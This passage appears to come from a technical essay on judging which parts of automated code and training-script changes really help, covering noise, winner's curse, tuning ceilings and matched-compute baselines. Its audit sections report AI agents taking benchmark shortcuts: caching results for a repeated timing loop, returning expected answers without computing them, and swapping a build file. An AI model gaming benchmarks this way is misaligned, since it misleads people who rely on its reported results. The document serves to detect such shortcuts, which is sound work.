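Researchers can identify an edit that makes a program faster without knowing why it works. One edit in the study duplicates a write to memory that the program never reads afterwards. The extra work should slow the program down, but it made the program 1% faster on the P100, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They had reported in 2020 that running times varied by less than 1% between measurements, so an effect this small needs careful, repeated measurement. They suggest that a programmer could remove an edit like this or write new tests for it.

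Another edit removes an instruction that synchronises threads. This edit improved speed by 4% on a newer GPU, the V100, but not on the P100, so the credit for an edit can depend on the hardware as well as on the other edits. The edit also violates Nvidia's programming guide, although the program passed every test.

In SIMCoV, the largest improvement came from an unsafe edit. GEVO removed checks that stop the program from reading beyond the edge of its grid, and this alone improved performance by 20%. The edited program passed its tests on a 100 by 100 grid but crashed on a 2,500 by 2,500 grid. Liou and colleagues then added a border of zeros around the grid, which made it safe to leave out the checks. The improvement fell to 14%, but they had learned from the edit that the program was wasting time on these checks, which had made up nearly a third of the instructions in that section of code.

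### Interactions in code written by language models

A language model usually edits whole functions, so its changes have fewer parts than GEVO's, but each part does more. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025) notes that researchers still understand little about how and why such patches work. Liou and colleagues suggest that high-level programming languages may limit interactions because they encourage programmers to keep parts of a program separate.

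That separation doesn't prevent redundancy, as an experiment with model-written modules shows. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, used language models to redesign a route-planning method that repeatedly removes some stops from a route and puts them back in better positions. They divided the method into seven modules and had a model evolve each one, testing it with the others fixed. They then added each new module alone to the original method, and removed each one from the finished method.

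The score is the optimality gap, which is how much longer a route is than the best known one, in percent. On the travelling salesman problem, with 1,000 rounds of improvement per run, the gap was 1.848 for the original method and 0.352 for the version with all seven new modules, a gain of 1.496 points. Yu and colleagues report the effects of single modules as percentages of two different starting gaps, so the table converts them to points:

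| New module | Gap falls when added alone | Gap rises when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which stops to remove | 1.361 | 0.032 |
| Deciding how many to remove | 1.042 | 0.561 |
| Building the first route | 0.736 | 0.009 |
| Deciding whether to accept a new route | 0.568 | 0.014 |
| Selecting the next operation | 0.464 | 0.036 |
| Updating the selection weights | 0.340 | 0.005 |
| Putting stops back | 0.176 | 0.005 |
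| Sum | 4.687 | 0.662 |

The improvements from adding each module alone add up to more than three times the actual gain, while the losses from removing each one add up to less than half of it. Both discrepancies suggest heavy redundancy. The module that chooses which stops to remove produces 91% of the gain on its own, but removing it loses almost none of the gain. The limited room for improvement as the gap nears zero doesn't fully explain this result. If each module had cut the remaining gap by the same proportion as it did alone, the final gap would have been about 0.05 instead of 0.352.

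These tests don't show which modules can replace each other, because that requires measuring them in pairs. The choice of stops and the number of stops to remove are a good first pair, since they have the largest effects alone. Measuring their interaction would take only one more version, the original with both modules added. A full factorial design, which tests every combination of the seven modules, needs 128 versions.

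The credit also depends on how long the method runs. With a limit of 60 seconds instead of 1,000 rounds, the module that puts stops back on its own reduced the gap by 1.815 points, and removing it raised the gap by 0.502. Removing the choice of stops now lowered the gap by 0.006. One possible reason is that the new module for putting stops back runs faster, which matters only when time is limited. Yu and colleagues measured the baseline and the ablations in separate batches, and warn that machine conditions may have affected the 60-second results.

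#### What a search loop records

Agents that test edits one after another measure interactions in only one order. In an experiment in *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents lowered a language model's loss from 0.9777 to 0.9730 with seven successful edits to its training script. Seven edits can be made in 5,040 different orders, and how much each edit lowers the loss could depend on the order.

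The order can even determine whether an agent keeps an edit. Suppose the agent tries the parts of the constructed example one at a time and keeps only those that raise the score. If it tries A first, it discards A because the score doesn't rise, then keeps B and C and finishes at 69. If it tries C first and then A, it keeps A because A adds five points, and adding B brings the score to 72. A search that discards every edit without an immediate benefit can therefore miss a synergy unless it retries discarded edits.

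Recording the effect of a group of edits without dividing it keeps more information. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, built a system that lists the functions and constants that differ between two versions of a program and stores this list with the change in every metric. In the constructed example, the entry for the whole change would list everything in A, B, C and D next to a gain of 12 points. The system compares each new version with the one it came from, and also with the original program when progress stalls. The comparison with the original can show that an edit that lowered the latest score is part of a series that has improved the program overall.

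Lin and colleagues tested this on programs that rank search results, using twelve datasets. Adding the records to an existing evolutionary system raised the mean ranking score on unseen queries from 0.323 to 0.346 and improved the score on nine of the datasets. The resulting programs also used about a third more tokens per query, which may explain some or all of the gain. But when the search also rewarded low token use, the system with the records still scored slightly higher, 0.305 against 0.296, with 11% fewer tokens. Group records can apparently help a model choose its next edit, but a reviewer who wants to know whether A needs C still has to test them separately.

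## Measurement noise and false credit

Suppose the scores in the constructed example, which have been exact so far, vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, drawing 500 new questions for each run would cause about that much variation. The difference between one run of the full change and one run of the version without A then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. A's true leave-one-out value is 3, but A will appear to lower the score in about one comparison in seven. The refactor D, which has no effect, will appear to add 3 points or more just as often.

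### Where the variation comes from

Scores vary for several reasons, and each has its own remedy:

- Training seed. If the program trains a model, the seed sets the initial weights and often the order of the data. Only more training runs average this out.
- Model sampling. A language model that chooses its words partly at random can answer the same question differently each time. Asking again averages this out.
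- Choice of test items. Different questions would give a different score. Rerunning the same questions can't reveal by how much, so the remedy is more questions.
- Machine timing. Running times depend on temperature, other jobs on the machine and where the program sits in memory.

Mistaking one source of variation for another can waste a lot of work. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek and compared many versions of the training data. Accuracy hardly changed, so they spent weeks building five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. The usual margin of error for a test of that size, ±3.4 points, covers only variation from the choice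 of test items. The standard deviation across the three runs, 4.4 points, is a rough estimate because there were so few runs, and the low score could be an occasional training failure instead of ordinary scatter.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated the sources by design. The experiment trained two kinds of agent to find a ball in small grid worlds, using the same 30 seeds for both, and then replayed every trained agent three times on the same maps. With a seeds, b maps and c plays per map, the variance of an agent's mean score on a fixed set of maps is

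σ²(seed) / a + σ²(seed and map) / (ab) + σ²(replay) / (abc).

The middle term is included because an agent trained with one seed may do unusually well on particular maps. Playing each map more often increases only c, which doesn't reduce the first two terms. A claim about new maps needs a fourth term, σ²(map) / b, to account for how much the maps vary in difficulty.

The choice of score also affects how many runs are needed. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. Detecting the same difference with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would take about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from replay randomness. Delta debugging produces the same sort of verdict whenever it applies a pass mark to a score.

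### How many runs a difference needs

Let s be the standard deviation of a single run and d the true difference between two versions. To detect d with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, a reviewer needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 15.7 s² / d²

runs of each version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. With s = 2, the constructed example needs:

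| Difference to detect | Points | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| The whole change | 12 | 1 |
| Removing B | 6 | 2 |
| Removing C | 4 | 4 |
| Removing A | 3 | 7 |
| A part worth one point | 1 | 63 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes that the reviewer already knows s, and estimating s takes a few more runs. The table still shows that halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, so the runs that easily confirm a gain may be far too few to show how much each part of the change contributed.

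Interactions take more runs to detect, because each estimate combines the scores of at least four versions. Detecting the five-point interaction between A and C takes about five runs of each of four versions. Detecting the three-way interaction of −2 points would take 63 runs of each of eight versions, or 504 in all.

A part can be worth keeping even if its measured effect isn't statistically significant. After seven runs with D and seven without, the 95% interval for its effect would extend about 2.1 points either side of the estimate. A reviewer should report that interval rather than just "no significant effect".

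#### Paired runs

Running two versions under the same conditions removes the variation they share. If both answer the same questions, any question that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the variance of a paired difference over n questions as (q − d²) / n, where q is the share of questions on which the versions disagree and d is the difference in accuracy.

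Suppose adding A turns 6% of the answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 3 points. Then q is 0.09 and d is 0.03, and the reviewer needs about 780 questions, each answered by both versions. If each version answered separate questions, the same comparison would take about 3,600 questions per version.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which AI agents tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. In 42 of the runs, the agent discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed still changed the loss, because graphics processors don't calculate in exactly the same way each time. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knew this could compare two recipes on the same seed and detect differences that would have been too small to see with different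 seeds.

Sharing a seed helps only if both versions use its random numbers in much the same way. If a part draws random numbers, removing it shifts every later draw, and the two runs may have little in common from then on. A part that changes a model's size also changes the initial weights the seed produces.

### All combinations of three training changes

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, used a full factorial design on an autoresearch training script. Their three changes halved the batch size, doubled one learning rate and halved the depth setting, which also made the model narrower. They trained each of the seven changed versions three times and the unchanged script five times, for a total of 26 five-minute runs on a Mac mini. Runs of the same version had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte. In this table, a positive number means a lower loss:

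| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller depth | 0.353 | 0.179 to 0.528 |
| Smaller batch | 0.121 | 0.023 to 0.219 |
| Higher learning rate | −0.002 | −0.017 to 0.013 |
| Interaction of batch and depth | 0.094 | −0.192 to 0.381 |

The depth effect is about nine times the noise, so almost any single comparison would show it. The learning rate had no detectable effect. The estimated interaction is more than twice the standard deviation of a run, but three seeds are too few to distinguish it from zero.

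These results are weak evidence about longer training. The unchanged script completed only 20 training steps in five minutes, while versions with a smaller batch or depth completed 38 to 133. The seeds changed only the initial weights, so the noise could be larger if the order of the data changed too.

Zanolini and Le calculated that measuring an interaction worth 1% of the baseline score would take 33 runs of each of four versions, or 132 in total. With that many runs, the true effect would be at the threshold of significance, so a test would detect it only half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80%, the standard used above, would take about twice as many runs.

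They then tested the interaction between batch and depth again, with ten new seeds for each of the four versions. They predicted beforehand that its 95% interval would exclude zero, but it ran from −0.014 to 0.155. The interval included zero mainly because the changed versions were noisier than the unchanged script. The standard deviation was 0.011 for the unchanged script, 0.035 with the smaller batch, 0.045 with the smaller depth and 0.112 with both. A reviewer who measures noise only on the unchanged script could therefore plan far too few runs. When two versions have different standard deviations, the sum of their variances should replace 2s² in the formula.

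### How often a useless change gets credit

Zanolini and Le also tested a change that could not help. They renamed a variable in the script from `t_start` to `t_begin` and made 20 comparisons, each between one run of the edited script and one run of the original. The edited script did better in eight of them. With a sample this small, that is consistent with the ten expected by chance.

Requiring three runs of each version and an improvement of at least 0.031 bits per byte worked much better. The renamed script passed none of six such comparisons, and at the measured noise level it would pass about 1% of them. However, the stricter check would also reject most real improvements smaller than the margin.

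The paper cites a larger experiment with unchanged code, Mengye Ren's *Outerloop* (2026). It uses a benchmark modelled on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to Zanolini and Le, 693 runs of the unchanged code led to an estimate that a single-seed check would credit about one useless change in seven, even though the benchmark requires an improvement of at least 64 training steps. At that rate, an agent that tried ten useless changes would have a 79% chance of getting credit for at least one.

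Agents often build on results like these. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares what agents concluded from their experiments with what the experiments had achieved:

| | nanoGPT speedrun | Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| "Improvements" that truly beat the run's best so far | 16% | 29% |
| "Improvements" that a later experiment built on | 91% | 52% |

In Chip-Bench, agents optimise hardware designs. Beating the best result so far is a demanding standard, because an edit can improve the version it started from without setting a record. Even so, an agent that builds on most of its apparent successes will probably submit a change with some useless parts.

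### Why the winning score is too high

An agent usually reports the score of the version that did best among many. Part of that version's lead is luck, so the reported gain tends to be too large. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang derive the average size of the error for a search that measures K candidates and picks the highest score. Let e be the standard deviation of the noise in each candidate's score and w the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects. If both are normally distributed and the test items are new, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

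κ × e² / √(e² + w²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Suppose an agent tests sixteen useless edits once each, with a noise of 2 points. The best will appear to gain about 3.5 points. If the edits' true effects also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's gain will be about 2.5 points too high.

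Luck matters even more when most edits are harmful. An edit that lowers the true score by 2 points still has a 16% chance of beating the old score if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. When it does, the apparent gain averages about one point.

Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposed rewrites were real improvements. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

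#### Remeasuring before dividing the gain

If the measured score for the full change is too high, each part gets too much credit. Suppose the agent in the constructed example reports 75 for the full change, 3 points of which are luck. The reviewer removes each part in turn and measures 69, 66, 68 and 72, using enough new runs to average out the noise. Subtracting these scores from 75 credits A, B, C and D with 6, 9, 7 and 3 points. Each part, including the refactor, gets 3 points too many.

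The reviewer should therefore set aside the reported score and measure the baseline and the full change again, with as many runs as the other versions. If the agent used the test questions to choose its edits, these runs need new questions, because the change may suit the old ones by chance. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adds a similar holdout test after coding agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts.

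The baseline also needs new runs, because its stored score may have been high by luck. If an agent compares every edit with that score on the same set of questions, it can reject useful edits whose gains are smaller than the lucky excess. Hu and Tang couldn't establish how often this happened.

Negative results have to stay in the record. With one run of each version, a reviewer who replaces every negative contribution with zero will credit D with 1.1 points on average, although its true effect is zero. Replacing negative interaction estimates with zero inflates them in the same way.

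### Errors across many tests

A test at the 5% level gives a useless part credit one time in twenty. With twenty useless parts and independent tests, the chance that at least one gets credit is 64%. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twenty uses a level of 0.25%. Holm's correction is less strict but gives the same protection:

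1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the part does nothing.
2. Compare the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, m.
3. Compare the next with 5% divided by m − 1, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that is too large, and give no credit to that part or to any after it.

The number of tests should include every planned comparison. For example, Reveron-Fonseca corrected for three main comparisons, although one never took place. The correction requires fewer extra runs than one might expect. With s = 2, detecting A's 3-point effect takes 7 runs of each version without a correction, 10 with Bonferroni's correction for four tests, and 14 with the correction for twenty.

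#### Searches that depend on earlier results

In an adaptive search, one wrong result can determine which versions the search tests next. If each of 12 independent tests is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Bringing this down to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.4% per test.

The ddmin search in the constructed example, with a pass mark of 71, also takes 12 tests. But its error rates depend on how close each score is to the pass mark, so they aren't all 5%. A + B + C has a true score of 72, and with one run per test and s = 2, it fails 31% of the time. Under the same conditions, B + C + D, which has a true score of 69, passes 16% of the time. Multiplying together each of the 12 tests' chances of being right gives a 39% chance that ddmin returns A + B + C.

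If A + B + C fails by bad luck, the search also keeps D, which is unnecessary. If A + B passes by good luck in the first test, the search permanently discards C, so the reviewer should confirm every reduction with new runs before accepting it. More runs also help when a combination is close to the pass mark. A + B + C has a 5% chance of failing with 11 runs and a 0.4% chance with 28.

The tests aren't independent if the pass mark comes from noisy scores. If the reviewer uses the lucky score of 75 for the full change and still sets the pass mark at eleven twelfths of the gain, it rises from 71 to 73.75. No version in the example has a true score that high, so with enough runs per test the search would return the whole change, including D.

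Agents that test their own edits face the same problem over a longer period. Hu and Tang point out that a standard test's error rate holds only for one candidate chosen in advance and measured on new items. It no longer holds if the agent first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the items in later rounds. In their experiments, neither of the two stricter acceptance rules they tested in full runs led to better final accuracy than keeping whichever version scored higher.

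Prime Intellect required agents to confirm a record with eight runs on fixed seeds and to beat the target loss by a margin that luck alone would achieve about once in a thousand attempts. Even so, a hundred useless attempts would have about a 10% chance of producing a record. The stronger models repeated their ablations after adding each new edit and dropped edits that had stopped helping. They tested borderline edits on three seeds before doing eight runs, whereas weaker models often abandoned an idea after one seed.

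### Running time and memory layout

When the score is a running time, repeating the measurement may not remove the error. Deleting a function moves the code after it to different memory addresses. Pieces of code may then start or stop competing for the same place in the processor's cache, so the program can become slower or faster even if it never called the deleted function.

In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed how large such effects can be. They changed the total length of the environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program, and the order in which the linker joined the program's compiled files. Neither affects what the program computes, but either could determine whether a higher level of compiler optimisation seemed to make it faster or slower.

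Removing a part in an ablation therefore changes the running time in two ways, because the program loses whatever the part did and the remaining code moves. A thousand runs of the same two builds would measure the combined effect precisely but wouldn't separate the two causes. Suppose random changes in layout alter the running time with a standard deviation of 2%. The difference between two builds then has a standard deviation of 2.8% from layout alone, however often the reviewer runs them.

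Curtsinger and Berger (2013) addressed this with *STABILIZER*, which repeatedly moves a program's functions, stack and heap data to random places in memory while it runs. Each measurement then averages over many layouts, so ordinary statistical tests can compare two versions. Using it on a standard set of benchmark programs, they could not distinguish the benefit of the compiler's highest optimisation level over the next highest from random noise.

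Without such a tool, a reviewer can build each version several times with different link orders and treat the build as another source of variation, like a training seed. The runs should also alternate between versions, so that a machine that slows down as it heats up affects both equally. The reviewer can also add some unused code to the baseline and measure it again. If that alone changes the running time by 1%, a 1% difference after removing a part is no evidence that the part matters.

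## Telling a new idea from retuned constants, extra computation or a benchmark shortcut

Suppose repeated runs have confirmed that A, the new search algorithm in the constructed example, raises the score once the longer output limit (C) is in place. The reviewer knows that A matters but not why. The new code might contain a better constant that would have helped the old algorithm just as much. It might examine ten times as many candidates before it stops, or rank them with a word list that the agent compiled from the benchmark's questions. Ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, because removing A also removes the constant, the extra candidates and the word list.

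To tell these cases apart, the reviewer has to strengthen the old program or change the test. Tuning the old program's constants shows how much of the gain needs no new code. Giving the old program as much computation as the new one shows how much of the gain comes from extra computation. Fresh test questions show whether the gain holds outside the benchmark.

A gain that remains after these checks comes from the structure of the new code, which may still be familiar to specialists. Ning and colleagues counted 157 architecture edits among the 1,197 trials in their main runs, or 13.1%. They call this a lower bound, since agents with other roles sometimes rewrote program structure too. They also say that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally novel as the original Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Measurements can show that an idea is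 new to a program and useful there, but a literature search is needed to tell whether it is new to the field.

### Retuned constants

Most programs contain constants that somebody chose by rough judgment, such as a step size or a number of restarts. A program's *tuning ceiling* is the best score reachable by adjusting these constants while its structure stays fixed. If s is the structure and θ the list of constants, then

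ceiling(s) = max over θ of score(s with θ).

The *tuning gap* is the new program's score minus the best score the old program can reach with retuned constants. If it is zero or negative, better constants alone could have produced the gain. If it is positive, that much of the gain needed new structure.

In the constructed example, C is the only constant that the change alters. Raising it increases the old algorithm's score to 61 and makes A useful, so tuning can show that an idea is good as well as that one is weak. But the agent left the old program's other constants alone, and tuning those might raise its score above 61. If it reached 66, A would be unnecessary.

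The comparison is fair only if both programs get similar tuning. An agent may adjust its own program's constants over dozens of rounds while the baseline keeps its original ones.

#### What evolutionary coding agents change

Pelleriti and colleagues used the tuning ceiling to study evolutionary coding agents. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains the programs, prompts and scores from 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The runs cover four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles into a space, and ten are C++ programming-contest problems. Their tool, EvoReplay, can rerun a recorded program or prompt with chosen changes.

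Their nine labels for edits mean the following:

| Type | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings only |
| Local refinement | Adjusts a routine without changing its role |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core block with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component beside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Computes the same result at lower cost |
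| Bug fix | Corrects a defect |
| Pruning | Removes a code path or feature |
| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a library |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common label for edits, but other types of edit were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed a library as for edits that didn't. The odds ratio was 1.61 for efficiency edits and 1.55 for architectural changes. However, tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits.

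These ratios are weak evidence about causes, because most edits had several labels. In one example, the model imported two optimisation libraries and replaced the whole algorithm in the same edit, so the rise in score counts towards both labels. External dependency is also the only type for which the researchers report that the automatic labels failed their check against a human annotator. A label can be a poor guide to an edit's effect, too. One "refactor" only moved a type definition to an earlier line, yet the score rose by 9,248 points, probably because the previous version didn't compile.

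In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. One run replaced a cooling rate of 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored the old value within five rounds, then deleted and restored it again. The amount of retuning depended on the model's output format. On one contest problem, lines that differed from a deleted line only in their numbers made up 20% of the changed code when a DeepSeek model wrote edits, and 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

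*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in autoresearch loops on four tasks. Over 500 rounds, the number of distinct kinds of proposal fell by 50% to 70% while the text of the edits stayed as varied as before, so many different-looking edits can contain very few ideas.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether 36 breakthroughs were repeatable by sending each original prompt to a model ten more times. The replays almost never reproduced the original program, but typically reached 76% of its score. They conclude that the gain depends more on the history in the prompt than on one particular program.

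However, reaching 76% of the original score can mean achieving much less than 76% of the gain, because the previous program may already have scored nearly as high. In one case that Pelleriti and colleagues describe, the replays reached 96% of the original score by what they call a "parent-revert". The term suggests that the replays returned to the previous program and kept little or none of the gain.

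#### Tuning an intermediate program

To estimate tuning ceilings, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and treated each in the same way:

1. A language model reads the program once and lists up to eight constants to tune, with a range for each. It leaves out constants that define the problem, such as the number of circles to pack.
2. EvoReplay moves the constants into a block where a tuner can change them. The median program had six.
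3. The tuner scores 24 settings. The first eight are random. It chooses the other 16 by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the earlier scores to pick promising settings.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and lowered the score of six. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score that the evolutionary run eventually reached. The tuned program matched or beat it in 13 cases, with a median difference of 0.025 in its favour. The largest improvement was on a geometry problem, where the run finished at 0.521 and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

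For these programs, tuning an intermediate program with 24 test runs was usually enough to replace the rest of the search. This is strong evidence that the later rounds found few new structural changes that mattered. It doesn't show that tuning the starting program would have been enough, because an intermediate program already contains the structural changes from earlier rounds. A reviewer judging a change should therefore tune the program as it was before the change.

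The evidence is also limited to mathematical tasks, and the paper gives no reason for comparing only 15 of the 36 programs with the final result. A program's true ceiling can't be below its current score, since its current constants are one of the possible settings, so the six lower estimates show that 24 trials can miss the ceiling. This makes the tuning gap look larger than it is. If a new program beats a briefly tuned baseline, the reviewer should tune the baseline for longer before crediting the new structure.

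The tuner could also change the numbers of iterations and restarts, often to five or ten times their original values. Some of the tuned programs may therefore have scored higher because they did more computation. The study doesn't separate the effect of this extra computation from the effect of better choices for the other constants.

Simple baselines are also a useful check on the systems that write the changes. Pelleriti and colleagues cite Gideoni and colleagues' *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) for the finding that simple methods can match elaborate evolutionary systems. For autoresearch, the natural baselines are the classical tuning algorithms that Ferreira and colleagues compared with language models.

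### Extra computation

Many programs score higher when they use more computation, for example by sampling more answers or training for longer. A *matched-compute baseline* is the old program given the same budget of model calls, tokens or running time as the new one. If it scores as well as the new program, the extra computation explains the gain.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that asks a language model several times for a better version of some code and returns the best answer. They then ran this program on its own code. The model proposed strategies such as beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, and the improved program was better at improving other code. The language model did not change. Such strategies can help by using each call better or by making more calls, and only a comparison at the same number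 of calls can separate these effects.

In the constructed example, the majority vote (B) makes five calls per question instead of one. A reviewer can compare the programs at the same number of calls by removing B from the new program or adding it to the old one. At one call, the new program without B scores 66, so A and C together add 6 points. At five calls, the old program with B scores 68 and the full change scores 72, so A and C add 4.

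Equal calls don't guarantee equal tokens, since C allows the model to write longer answers. To isolate the search algorithm, the reviewer has to hold both the number of calls and the output limit fixed:

| Calls per question | Output limit | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | Longer | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 5 | Old | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| 5 | Longer | 69 | 72 | 3 |

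The algorithm adds 0, 3 or 5 points depending on the budget. Any report that A "works" should therefore state the number of calls and the output limit. It should also state how many tokens each version used, because two programs with the same limit can produce answers of different lengths.

#### Which resource to match

Ning and colleagues describe a case where the measured benefit of a change depends on which resource is held equal. Their agents improved the training of a small language model within a fixed running time. One agent replaced a slow attention implementation with a faster one. Later agents used the time saved to train on more tokens, and the model's score rose. The faster code accounts for the gain when versions are compared at equal running time, but most or all of that benefit would disappear at an equal number of training tokens, since the new code does the same calculation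 faster.

It is usually best to match the resource that the user pays for. For a program that answers questions through a paid service, that is probably tokens. Lin and colleagues' ranking programs, for example, used about a third more tokens per query than the comparison system's programs. For a training run on rented processors, running time is a better choice.

Reviewers should also distinguish the computation used to run a program from the computation used to find it. An agent can make thousands of model calls while writing a program that doesn't call a model at all. Those calls don't explain why the program is better than the baseline, but they matter when judging whether one agent is better than another at writing programs.

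#### A comparison of agents by cost

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a claim of the second kind. The PerfAgent system has a coding agent speed up code in real software repositories. Before the agent starts, PerfAgent measures where the program spends its time and gives the agent a summary. After each patch, it runs the relevant tests, measures again and prompts the agent to continue, for up to five rounds. It keeps the fastest correct patch.

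Five rounds cost more than one, so Deng and colleagues compared PerfAgent with five separate attempts by another agent, OpenHands. They picked the best of the five using the benchmark's hidden tests, which gave OpenHands an advantage that no real user would have. Both agents ran on GPT-5.1. The table shows the share of tasks on which a patch was correct, came within 5% of a human expert's speedup and passed a check for cheating, together with the average cost per task where the paper gives it:

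| | GSO, 102 tasks | SWE-fficiency-Lite, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, one attempt | 19.6% | 26% |
| OpenHands, best of five | 26.5% ($11.01) | 68% ($9.91) |
| PerfAgent with timing feedback only | 29.4% | 46% |
| PerfAgent | 39.2% ($2.88) | 74% ($4.25) |

PerfAgent did better than the baseline on both benchmarks for less than half the money. This is stronger evidence than a win at equal cost would have been, and extra attempts alone can't explain the result on GSO.

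The evidence is weaker on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Taking the best of five attempts raised the OpenHands score by 42 points and left PerfAgent ahead by only six tasks out of 100, with one run of each system. Best-of-five also produced a correct patch more often, on 99 tasks compared with 90.

PerfAgent uses a different agent program from OpenHands, which might account for part of its lead. The version with only timing feedback is a closer comparison because it uses the same agent program and five-round loop as PerfAgent. It achieved half of PerfAgent's improvement over a single OpenHands attempt on GSO, and about two fifths on SWE-fficiency-Lite. The rest came from adding the profiling summaries and the test results, whose effects depend on each other. On GSO, adding only the test results lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.6%, but adding them to a version that already had the summaries raised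 it from 34.4% to 39.2%.

Another way to test the effect of computation is to increase the finished system's budget. Deng and colleagues doubled PerfAgent's spending limit on SWE-fficiency-Lite from $5 to $10 per task, and its score rose only from 74% to 77%.

### Benchmark shortcuts

A benchmark shortcut raises the score by exploiting something particular to the test. For example, Codex wrote verse numbers into its code in Askarbekuly and colleagues' experiment. A useful criterion from *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is that a real optimisation should bring a similar benefit when the benchmark's data is replaced with equivalent data.

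Reviewers should apply this check to each part as well as to the whole change. Suppose A helps only because it contains a word list taken from the benchmark's questions. On fresh questions, the baseline might still score 60 and the full change 69. The full change keeps nine of its 12 points, so it looks sound. But it also scores 69 without A, so A's leave-one-out value has fallen from 3 points to 0.

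The baseline also needs a new score, because the fresh questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. The change in a part's contribution between the two sets of questions combines four average scores, as an interaction does, so detecting the change takes twice as many runs of each version as an ordinary ablation.

#### Two audits of faster code

Cui and colleagues gave seven combinations of a language model and an agent program the same 12 tasks, each of which was to speed up a working but slow C program. Some of the first results were implausibly good. The largest speedup recorded in the audit was 492.8 times, while the highest that the researchers accepted anywhere in the benchmark was 23.5 times.

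The researchers screened the results automatically, then an expert inspected the suspicious ones. They found seven shortcuts. In four cases the program produced the expected answers without doing the intended computation, and in two it skipped required work. In the seventh, the agent had substituted a file in the build process, and the researchers discarded the resulting speedup of 110 times. They reran the other six with task descriptions that ruled out shortcuts. Three of these runs gave speedups of 10 to 13 times, and the other three gave 1.0 to 1.2 times. Two of the low results came from a task on which no accepted speedup exceeded 1.3 times.

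The new runs show what the agents could achieve under stricter rules, but not how much the legitimate parts of the original patches contributed, since the agents wrote new code. To measure that, the researchers would have had to revert only the shortcut in each patch and test what remained. Seven out of 84 is also not a reliable estimate of how often agents take shortcuts, because one expert made the judgments, the audit didn't cover every result, and each agent had one run per task.

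Deng and colleagues audited the version of PerfAgent that received only timing feedback, on the 100 tasks of SWE-fficiency-Lite. A detector flagged 18 of its fast patches, and 14 of these stored results or other information for later use. The benchmark timed the same workload many times in a loop, so a patch could do the work once and then return the saved result.

The researchers then timed only the first run and let the agent try again. The number of flagged patches fell from 18 to 3, and the share of tasks on which the agent seemed to match an expert fell from 62% to 49%. Without the flagged patches, that share was 44% before the change and 46% after, so the overall fall came from having fewer flagged patches.

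Storing results is a normal way to make software faster, so the code alone may not show whether a patch is a shortcut. One flagged patch delayed calculating a rotated shape until another part of the program needed it. The benchmark rotated the shape repeatedly but never used it, so the calculation never ran. Timing the patch on a workload that uses the rotated shape would show whether it saves time in practice.

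#### Choosing fresh workloads

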